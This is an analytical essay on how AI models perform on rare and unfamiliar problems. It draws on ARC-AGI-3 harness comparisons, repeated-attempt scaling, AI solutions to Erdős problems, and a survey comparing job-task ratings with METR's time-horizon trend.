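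The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge of the world would help as little as possible. To keep the games novel, they considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. The score compares the number of actions a player takes with the number people need, so a system that tries everything until something works scores badly.

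People can solve all of the games. In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1%, and the next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

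### Why one model has two scores

The two set-ups differ in how much the model remembers. A harness is the software that shows a model each new screen and passes its move back to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the developer built for its own model. For Astra, these features keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the older parts of a long conversation.

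OpenAI had complained in July that these features were missing. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while cutting its output to a sixth. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

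ARC Prize tested Astra in both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning set to "none" in the Provider Adapter harness than at maximum effort in the Standard one. TNW also corrects a widely circulated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which had appeared in its own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%.

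The Standard figure is fairer for comparing companies' models, but the higher figure seems more relevant for forecasting what AI will do at work, since an employer would leave the memory on. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, instead accepts general settings that any customer can use and rejects harnesses made for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Opus 5. By Chollet's rule, it would count only if nobody had adapted the company's software to the games.

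With its memory on, Astra also learned quickly, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model had worked out the rules, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even when they eventually won. Astra tracked the games in its own compact notation, listing the positions of objects and the moves still to make.

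This is the best evidence so far that an AI system can learn the rules of something unfamiliar while doing it, but it isn't conclusive, because Astra may have practised on similar games. ARC Prize believes that models had practised on puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks. Those benchmarks represented colours as numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 named the right colours in its reasoning without being told which number stood for which colour, so its training probably included many ARC puzzles. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the successful attempts. Developers could do the same with ARC-AGI-3's 25 public games. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which makes them much tidier than most work, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

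### Uneven ability

Before Astra, the scores on these games were hard to reconcile with a single general ability. GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, but it scored 7.8% on these games, which ordinary people can solve. Poor memory explains much of the low score. But even with its memory restored, Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, and we would expect a person who could prove the conjecture to do better.

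This unevenness makes it hard to put people and AI models on one scale. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models, so no single ranking of difficulty fits both, and it tries four separate skills instead. A system that does a clerk's hardest regular work may therefore still fail on a rare problem that a new clerk could solve without help.

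The ARC Prize Foundation explains the unevenness by arguing that reasoning models can automate work in a field if the underlying model already knows the field well and the field offers exact feedback on whether an answer is right. On this view, the models are strong in mathematics and programming because both conditions hold there, and weak where either fails. If this is right, they should do poorly on many rare problems, which meet neither condition. However, the foundation wrote this when every model scored below 1% on its games. Astra later succeeded on games designed so that knowledge of a field would not help, which counts against the strongest form of the claim.

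A change to a popular index in October 2026 gives some further evidence of unevenness. *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, an article in the Czech business newspaper Hospodářské noviny, reports that Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index to include a large share of secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. Chinese open models' scores fell by tens of percent overnight, while expensive American models did well. Perhaps the Chinese models' skill on familiar tests had not carried over to unclear ones. Or the new tasks may be harder, in which case weaker models would fall further even if all skills transferred equally.

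### Training one skill at a time

AI companies' spending also suggests that transfer is limited. Much recent training takes place in reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, describes a supply chain of companies that build these environments, for instance to teach AI systems to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. A system that transferred skills as well as people do would hardly need separate training for Excel.

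Building a separate environment for each rare problem gets expensive. A system that learned each kind of case separately could need thousands of environments for the clerk's job alone, and other jobs would need their own. Epoch AI thinks developers can, in principle, train on everything and keep raising every benchmark as long as they have the data and computing power, but in the contingent world they would have to pay for each percentage point. A rare problem might then remain unsolved because its environment would cost more than the solution was worth.

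In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) uses this spending to argue against short forecasts. He reasons that if models will soon learn on the job, there's no point in training them on every piece of software beforehand, and if they won't, AI that can do whatever people can is not close. He is puzzled by people who expect such AI soon but are also enthusiastic about the current training.

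Patel's main example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a textbook image classification problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thinks this answer misses why people are useful. One lab's slides differ from another's, and next week the biologist will have another small task peculiar to her lab. It isn't worth building a training process for each. An employer needs somebody who can learn the task from a few explanations and some experience, then apply what they learned to new slides. Patel estimates that a worker does a hundred things a day that take judgement and knowledge of the particular workplace, and that these tasks change from day to day.

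Patel considers two objections. One is that companies only need to train an automated AI researcher, which can then invent a better way to learn. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could do this. A later section discusses what forecasts assume about this possibility. The other objection is that teaching a skill once, in training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it again for every customer. Patel agrees about browsers and other common tools but thinks people underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one company.

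Patel's dilemma is less strict than it sounds, because environments might teach a model how to learn. Someone who has learned 50 computer programs learns the 51st faster, partly because they have good habits, such as trying things safely and writing down what worked. A reader makes this argument in a comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Training on ordinary text gave models broad common sense, and the reader suggests that practice in enough varied environments could similarly produce agents that can enter a new situation, take notes and work it out. Astra's performance in September fits this argument better than it fits Patel's scepticism, though the reservation about practice on similar games still applies.

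Models may still gain abilities they lack now. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do. The table didn't mention answering questions, programming or mathematics, and people who extrapolated from the abilities of the time missed all three. Erdil's point applies to rare problems too, but it doesn't show which missing abilities will arrive or when.

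### Learning on the job

A system can learn on the job in at least two ways. It can keep notes and read them later, or its developer can retrain the model on the experience of many copies.

Notes already help AI agents, at least in games. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that revises its own set of skills as it plays. The agent scored 20.54% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games at a cost of $774. Hermes, another agent that updates its skills, scored 8.25% at a cost of $5,674. Both agents used the same model, so the difference came from how they gathered and used what they learned.

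One system's notes can also help another. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the 25 public games. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 out of 100 using manuals from GPT-5.6. Bedi's company makes agent software, and Flash had instructions, so the score is weak evidence about how well Flash handles something new. But offices cope with many rare problems in the same way. One clerk works out how to deal with the abolished currency and leaves a note, so the next clerk doesn't have to.

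As the same reader argues in a comment, pooling experience could make a bigger difference. An AI system might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a skill and still learn it sooner, because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting data. A clerk who handles 20 bills a day would see a one-in-a-million problem about once in 200 years. Copies that together handled 10 million bills a day would see it about ten times a day.

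This works only for problems that many workplaces share. If only one company uses an odd approval form, copies working elsewhere never encounter it, and the company may not want a developer to train on its records. The reader's extreme example is the skill of winning a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

Patel also expects pooling to have diminishing returns. He doubts that the millionth AI consultant would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed, and guesses that the benefit may follow a power law in the number of copies. The theory of separate skills in the previous section implies a similar pattern. Patel predicted in December 2025 that companies would release an early form of learning on the job within a year, but that AI might take another five to ten years to match people at it.

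### Knowing what success looks like

Both ways of learning on the job need a sign of whether an attempt worked. ARC-AGI-3 provides one, because a level ends when the player wins. The slide doesn't show whether the dot was a macrophage, so a system that guessed wrong would not learn from the mistake unless the biologist corrected it.

One practitioner's experience with AI agents suggests that this is where many of the remaining failures are. The practitioner reports that most of the benefit of AI so far has come from rarer and rarer tasks moving from unsolved to nearly solved, as the optimists would expect. Agents still struggle with tasks slightly outside what they do well, when they can't tell what a successful result would look like, and especially when the result isn't ordinary text. They fail much more often because they can't see what went wrong in a small step than because they lack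 a long-term plan. This is one person's impression, without counts, but it agrees with the foundation's view that exact feedback makes a field easy to automate.

Many of the clerk's rare problems give no feedback for a long time. If a system confuses two suppliers with the same name, the payment goes through normally, and the unpaid supplier may not complain for weeks. Until then, a system that learned from its own results would count the payment as a success and might well repeat the mistake on the next bill.

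## Can repeated attempts solve problems a system rarely gets right?

A system that can tell when an attempt has worked doesn't need to succeed the first time. It can make many attempts and keep one that works. Suppose each attempt solves a problem with chance p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with chance (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63% if p is 1%, but only about 1% if p is 0.01%. Reaching a 50% chance takes 69 attempts at p = 1% and about 6,900 at p = 0.01%.

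### Why the gains slow down

On any one problem, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as attempts add up. The average over many problems can fall much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed attempts by Pythia language models at 128 mathematics problems. Failure fell exponentially on each problem, but the average over all of them followed a power law. (They track the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is nearly the same as the failure rate once failures are few.)

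The difference arises because p varies between problems. After k attempts, the system has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/k, so most of those left have a p of about 1/k or less. The average failure rate then depends on how many such problems there are. Let f(p) be the density of problems that the system solves with chance p. The average failure rate after k attempts is

∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

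For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), which is tiny unless p is near zero. Suppose that f(p) ≈ C × p^(b−1) there, with C and b constant. Substituting u = kp gives

average failure rate ≈ C × ∫ p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, doesn't depend on k. If b is less than 1, the density rises towards zero, so there are many problems that the system almost never solves. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse: under mild conditions, a power law in the number of attempts can arise only from a density of this form.

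With b = 0.3, making ten times as many attempts cuts the number of failures roughly in half. The last column below assumes that f(p) = 0.3 × p^(−0.7) over the whole range of p from 0 to 1, so a single attempt succeeds 23% of the time on average.

| Attempts per problem | Chance of success, p = 1% | Chance of success, p = 0.01% | Problems still unsolved, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 76.9% |
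| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% | 44.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1.0% | 22.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 11.3% |

Cutting the number of failures to a tenth would require allowing about 2,150 times as many attempts per problem. The total number of attempts rises more slowly than this limit, because the system can stop once it has solved a problem. Raising the limit tenfold increases the total about fivefold. But the last solutions take many attempts. One more attempt at each problem still unsolved after 100 attempts solves about one in 330 of them. After 1,000 attempts, one more solves about one in 3,300.

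The value 0.3 is only an illustration, since b depends on the model and the problems. If the system has no chance of solving some problems, the failure rate stops falling before it reaches zero. Improving the model may also take fewer resources than making more attempts. Raising p from 0.01% to 1%, perhaps through transfer from other problems, does about as much as making 100 times as many attempts.

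### Picking out the right answer

Schaeffer and colleagues count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct. To benefit, a user has to know which attempt is correct. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, 100 attempts produce about one right answer and 99 wrong ones, and choosing the most common answer usually won't find the right one.

The checker also has to be more accurate when success is rarer. Suppose it accepts every right answer and mistakenly accepts 1% of wrong ones. If 1% of attempts are right, about half of the answers it accepts are right. If 0.01% of attempts are right, only about 1% of the accepted answers are. Making more attempts doesn't raise that share, because accepted wrong answers increase in proportion to accepted right ones.

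Mathematics comes close to having a perfect checker. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer verifies every step. People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove.

### Problems that nobody had tried

Open mathematical problems suit this kind of test because models can't have memorised the solutions. Many of those AI has solved come from Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began cataloguing Erdős's problems on a website. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 1,217 problems there, of which 652 were unsolved in September. Some of the catalogued problems are central to whole fields. Many others attracted little attention and turned out to be easy once somebody worked on them.

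"Open" on the site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open problems, but it had found them in existing papers, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports. By February 2026, AI tools had helped clear around 100 problems, at first by searching the literature, and had produced original, valid proofs in at least two cases, according to Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026).

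The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports that Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, cautioned against reading too much into a problem's age, since an old problem may be open because nobody really tried it. Tao thinks autonomous AI is well suited to the long tail of obscure problems, which often have straightforward solutions, while harder ones still need people and AI working together. Like the clerk's abolished currency, these neglected problems are rare but often easy.

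A system with a low success rate can still solve many problems if it attempts enough of them. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems showed a success rate of 1–2% in January 2026, mostly on easier problems. At that rate, one attempt at each of 650 open problems would solve about ten. The public would hear mostly about those ten, and Tao considers this bias one of the biggest obstacles to estimating the true success rate.

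Google DeepMind reported that its agent AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of the 353 mathematical problems it tried (The Indian Express, *Google DeepMind claims AI progress*). *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026) puts the cost at a few hundred dollars per solution and adds that a simpler agent, which alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean, later solved the same nine. The simpler agent cost more on the hardest problems, so how a system organises its attempts matters as well as how many it makes.

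Neglect doesn't explain every success. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1946 and many mathematicians had worked on. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) notes that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

### A fixed list of hard problems

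To measure success rates properly, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI models the same 68 conjectures. Bloom chose open problems he thought were especially interesting and difficult, and would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. Each model had one attempt per conjecture to prove or disprove it in Lean without human help, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It could consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

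A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts. These were less systematic and often had larger budgets. The combined results were as follows.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
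| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest Erdős problem still open. Astra made 172 attempts at the 56 problems in the table that it never solved. If each attempt had had a 2% chance of success, Astra would have had a 97% chance of solving at least one, so its average chance on those problems was probably below 2%. But it made only about three attempts at each problem, far too few to tell whether p for any one of them was 1% or zero.

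The further solutions cost more than the first two. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate about $10,000 per solution for the benchmark run, which cost roughly $20,000. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, so three more solutions took about $200,000, or nearly $70,000 each. Some of that money went on solving problems 74 and 126 again, so the increase isn't a clean measurement of diminishing returns, but it is consistent with the formula.

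Requiring proofs in Lean probably lowers the scores. According to Epoch AI, the proof that settled the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the prose version could cite. A model could find a correct argument and still run out of money while formalising it.

### What a saturated test shows

Astra did far better that same month on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with known but unpublished answers. It scored 97.6%, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports. Fourteen months earlier, when the test was new, the best score was about 5%.

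Some of that rise came from repairs to the test. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI found in January 2026 that its grader had mishandled one problem. In June it released a second version, with 43 Tier 4 problems, after correcting errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Digital Applied (2026) reports that models scored higher on the new version but kept roughly the same order, and infers that the old version had marked correct answers as wrong. The checker was unreliable for a while even though every problem had a known answer.

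More attempts probably explain only a small part of the rise. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs and eight across both, raising its score from 13% to 17%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Later models solved nearly all the problems, so they must have got much better at ones that earlier models almost always failed. That supports the optimists, since a very low score today may be a poor predictor of next year's.

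However, Tier 4 is a poor sample of unusual problems. A person had already solved each one, so existing methods were enough. OpenAI also had access to 28 of the original 48 test problems and their solutions. The set is so small that a system that fails on 5% of similar problems would still get all 43 right about 11% of the time, and a kind of problem that makes up one case in 80,000 would almost certainly not appear. Astra's 3% score on the Erdős set shows that a model can saturate one hard test and fail most of another in the same subject.

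### Hundreds of results at once

By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had already solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems on Epoch AI's list, according to its *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Astra had not solved twelve of the 17 in any of Epoch AI's attempts. OpenAI solved many of the 17 with a different, unreleased model and published the results on 6 October.

The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. OpenAI therefore seems to have got most of them by trying many problems, without needing a huge number of attempts at each.

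There is about one group of results for every 11 problems posed. This isn't a success rate, because a group can contain several results and OpenAI published those it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Some mathematicians also suspect that the model came up with some of the questions itself. If so, the 4,000 problems may be easier for it than problems someone else chose.

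Mathematicians have not finished checking the results. One day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one invalidated a construction that the other two used. It also revised 14 more. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

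Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs at the end of November. If each group has one main result, that is about 156 results, or 4% of the problems posed. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and accepts that those without Lean proofs may contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the work to be right or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

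Checking the rest by hand will be slow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A smaller project, First Proof, used 30 expert referees in its second round to review 39 AI submissions on ten research problems, with two or three referees for each, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. In the first round, OpenAI claimed to have solved six of ten problems, then withdrew one claim, as eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports.

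### Problems without a proof checker

Most rare problems at work have no equivalent of Lean. An AI system could draft 100 letters about who should bear the loss for the clerk's flooded delivery, but no program can pick out the right one. A person could read all 100, though it might be cheaper to have that person write the letter. Some cases have a partial check. For instance, if the system converts the abolished currency wrongly, the total may not match the bank statement.

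Scientific ideas often take a long time to check. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao* uses the history of astronomy to argue that confirming a correct idea can take decades or longer, and that the better theory may make worse predictions in the meantime. A system that kept only the attempts with the best immediate results could throw away the right one.

Somebody also has to notice which problems are worth 100 attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom gave the models precisely stated conjectures, and they point out that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematical research. Making 100 attempts at every bill the clerk handles would multiply the cost by up to 100 to catch a few odd ones.

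Treating attempts as independent can also make them look more useful than they are. In the table with b = 0.3, a single attempt succeeds 23% of the time. If that rate applied to every problem, ten attempts would solve 93% of them, but in the table they solve only 56%. A failure is evidence that the problem is hard for this system, so the next attempt is more likely to fail too. After ten failures, using a different model or asking a person might help more than an eleventh attempt.

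Some systems are designed to share information between attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, Anthropic staff ran separate copies of Claude Mythos on the unit distance problem, then had one copy summarise the ideas and pass them to others. Sharing lets later attempts build on earlier progress, but they can also inherit a mistake, as OpenAI's two dependent manuscripts did.

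At work, an attempt can change the problem. If the clerk's system wrongly admits a debt in a letter to a bankrupt supplier's administrator, it can't try again from the same starting point, because the administrator now has the letter.

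## Does progress on benchmarks match progress on ordinary work?

Most office work can't be checked by a program the way Lean checks proofs, so the best available check is the opinion of someone who has done the job. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech collected more than 60,000 such opinions on AI models' answers to ordinary job tasks. Their results look quite different from METR's, which come mostly from software tasks that a program can mark.

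### Asking people who do the work

Mertens and colleagues took 18,786 tasks from O\*NET, the American job database, and used GPT-4 to select the 11,768 on which a language model could cut a worker's time by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote examples of nearly all of the selected tasks, each about 150 words long and including the information needed to answer. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 examples.

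The researchers tested 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and five of them answered each example. The raters had at least six months' experience in the occupation, and nobody told them that AI had written the answers. Before rating, they had to confirm that the example was realistic and representative of the task. The researchers replaced about 43% of their initial data, for reasons such as failed attention checks and contradictory answers.

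Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would probably judge it. Answers scoring 6 or less needed editing or redoing. A 7 meant the answer was usable without edits but only just good enough, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's work, and a 9 meant it was better than that. 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8 and 27% scored 9.

On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' share of usable answers rose steadily from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. But the researchers' fitted curve never reached 80% for tasks longer than about five minutes, so an employer who needed that success rate could have used even the best models for very little work.

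### When a task gets ten times longer

To see how success depends on length, the researchers fitted much the same curve as METR does:

log-odds of success = a + β × log10(time a person needs)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and β is the success–duration slope. For the job tasks, β was −0.27, so making a task ten times longer multiplies the odds by e^(−0.27), or 0.76. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the formula to METR's 2025 data, β was −1.08, so the same increase in length multiplies the odds by 0.34.

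The table shows what each slope does to a model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks.

| Success–duration slope | 6 minutes | 1 hour | 10 hours | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.27 (job tasks) | 66% | 60% | 53% | 47% |
| −1.08 (METR's tasks) | 82% | 60% | 34% | 15% |
| −2 (one model on METR's tasks) | 92% | 60% | 17% | 3% |

The last row is there because −1.08 probably understates how fast any single model's success rate falls as METR's tasks get longer. The gap Kwa and colleagues found between 50% and 80% horizons implies a slope of about −2 in these units. The shallower slope presumably comes from pooling models of very different ability, since averaging several steep curves that drop at different task lengths gives a flatter one.

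If success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, a small improvement can take models from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a particular length. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. If success rates fall only gradually, the same improvement raises them a little at every length, which they call a rising tide.

A flat slope also makes the time horizon a poor summary of what a model can do. On the researchers' fitted curve, the best models of late 2025 would have an 80% horizon of about three minutes and a 50% horizon of about 1,400 hours, or eight months of full-time work. The 50% figure is extrapolated far beyond the data, but it shows that a model with a long 50% horizon can still be unreliable on much shorter tasks.

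### Which kind of task is improving faster?

Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task the best models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than METR's trend. The doubling time is short mostly because success falls only slightly as tasks get longer. In their fit for the best models, doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.093, while a release date one year later raises them by 0.411, so a doubling is offset in 0.093/0.411 of a year, or 2.7 months. With a steeper slope of −1.08 per tenfold increase in length, the same yearly improvement would give a doubling time of nine and a half months.

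The researchers therefore prefer success rates, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

METR's figures imply much faster progress on tasks of a fixed length than on the job tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the time horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. With a slope between −1.08 and −2, models that complete a given kind of task 60% of the time would complete it 85% to 95% of the time a year later. On the job tasks, their success rate would rise from 60% to 69% over the same period.

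On this comparison, performance improved considerably faster on the benchmark than on ordinary work. However, METR's agents could use tools and try things out, while the models in the survey wrote a single answer. The rate of improvement METR measures also depends on which tasks are in the suite. With the previous version of the suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Changing the tasks raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%.

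### Why the slopes differ

METR's slope may be steeper because its suite includes tasks of a few seconds that models almost always get right. But when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope only changed from −1.08 to −0.99.

The survey's raters estimated how long each task takes, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks. Errors in those estimates could flatten the survey's curve. The researchers simulated this by starting with METR's slope of −1.08 and adding random errors. Half of the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of at least 5.5 to flatten the slope to the survey's −0.27. Errors that large seem unlikely, but smaller ones may account for part of the gap.

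The flat slope doesn't seem to come from combining many models and occupations, which could hide steep curves. Nearly all the individual models had slopes much flatter than METR's, and comparing tasks within the same occupation made the slope flatter still, at −0.17. The slope was −0.36 when raters saw the answers in a fixed order and −0.24 when the order was random.

Careless ratings could also explain the survey's flatter slope, since a rater who picks numbers at random will give long and short tasks the same score on average. In the table above, as task length rises from 6 minutes to 10 hours, success falls by 48 percentage points with METR's pooled slope and by 13 points with the survey's. Nearly three-quarters of all ratings would have to be unrelated to quality for random ratings alone to produce that difference.

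The slope does vary between kinds of work.

| Job family | Usable answers | Average task | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | no clear slope |
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 2.9 hours | −0.39 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | −0.14 |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours | −0.18 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 |
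| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | no clear slope |

Repair work scores well partly because the screening removed purely physical tasks. Even for computer and mathematical jobs, the slope is far from METR's, so subject matter can't fully explain the difference.

Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task may matter more. METR's tasks are relatively deterministic, such as finding a subtle bug, while job tasks often have no single right answer and draw on a wider mix of knowledge. An agent either finds the bug or doesn't, but a sales plan can contain a weak paragraph and still be usable. The researchers also offer a simple model of what sets the slope. Suppose that a task taking time T contains N critical steps, with

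N = N₀ × T^γ

and that the model succeeds if it gets through all N without a fatal mistake. The number of steps it can manage varies from one attempt to the next. If the logarithm of that number has a logistic distribution with spread σ, the success–duration slope is −γ/σ.

If σ were the same for both sets of tasks, γ would be four times as large for METR's. If a METR task that takes ten times longer has ten times as many critical steps, a job task that takes ten times longer would then have only 1.8 times as many. This fits METR's observation in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seem to have the skills for single steps but struggle to string many actions together.

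The survey's design may also have removed much of what makes long tasks hard. A tenth of the examples would take a person 25 hours or more, yet each prompt was about 150 words long and each answer at most 700. In a real job, somebody might spend most of those 25 hours finding out what the prompt already states. The model would then be doing a short task with a long duration attached to it, and length would appear to matter less than it does. (The researchers point out that the word limit, if it had any effect, probably hurt the answers to long tasks and so made the slope steeper.)

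### Newer models and larger models

Newer models were better than older ones by about the same amount on tasks of every length. The slopes relating performance to task length were within 0.01 of each other for the best models of 2023–2024 and those of 2025. This pattern is the main evidence for a rising tide, and it held in most job families.

Model size, by contrast, made the most difference on short tasks. Models with more than 100 billion parameters had a slope of −0.32, compared with −0.23 for smaller ones. In the fitted curves, the larger models' advantage was about 10 percentage points on 10-minute tasks and 6 points on 17-hour tasks. The difference in slope remained after accounting for release dates.

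Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may require extra training in how to combine smaller ones, which adding parameters doesn't provide. In experiments with artificial tasks, Huang and colleagues found that increasing model size particularly helped with rare ones. The two studies measured such different things that the contrast between them is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat evidence about long tasks as evidence about rare tasks.

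### Where the rare problems went

The survey's design excluded most rare problems. If the clerk had been a rater and had received an example about the flooded delivery, the clerk might have called it realistic but would hardly have called it representative of paying bills. The researchers would then have supplied another example.

Each prompt also had to contain everything the model needed. A prompt testing whether a system notices that two suppliers share a name would have to mention both suppliers, which would reveal the problem. The initial screening had already dropped the 37% of O\*NET tasks that GPT-4 classified as ones where a language model would save little time.

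Raters reported how often each task comes up in their job, but Mertens and colleagues analyse success by task duration, not frequency. An analysis by frequency would still leave most of the question unanswered, because even everyday tasks, such as paying bills, include rare, odd cases.

Even a random sample would not have helped much. If case frequencies within each task followed a power law with exponent −1.5, failing every case outside the 1,000 most common would lower a model's overall success rate by only 2.4 percentage points.

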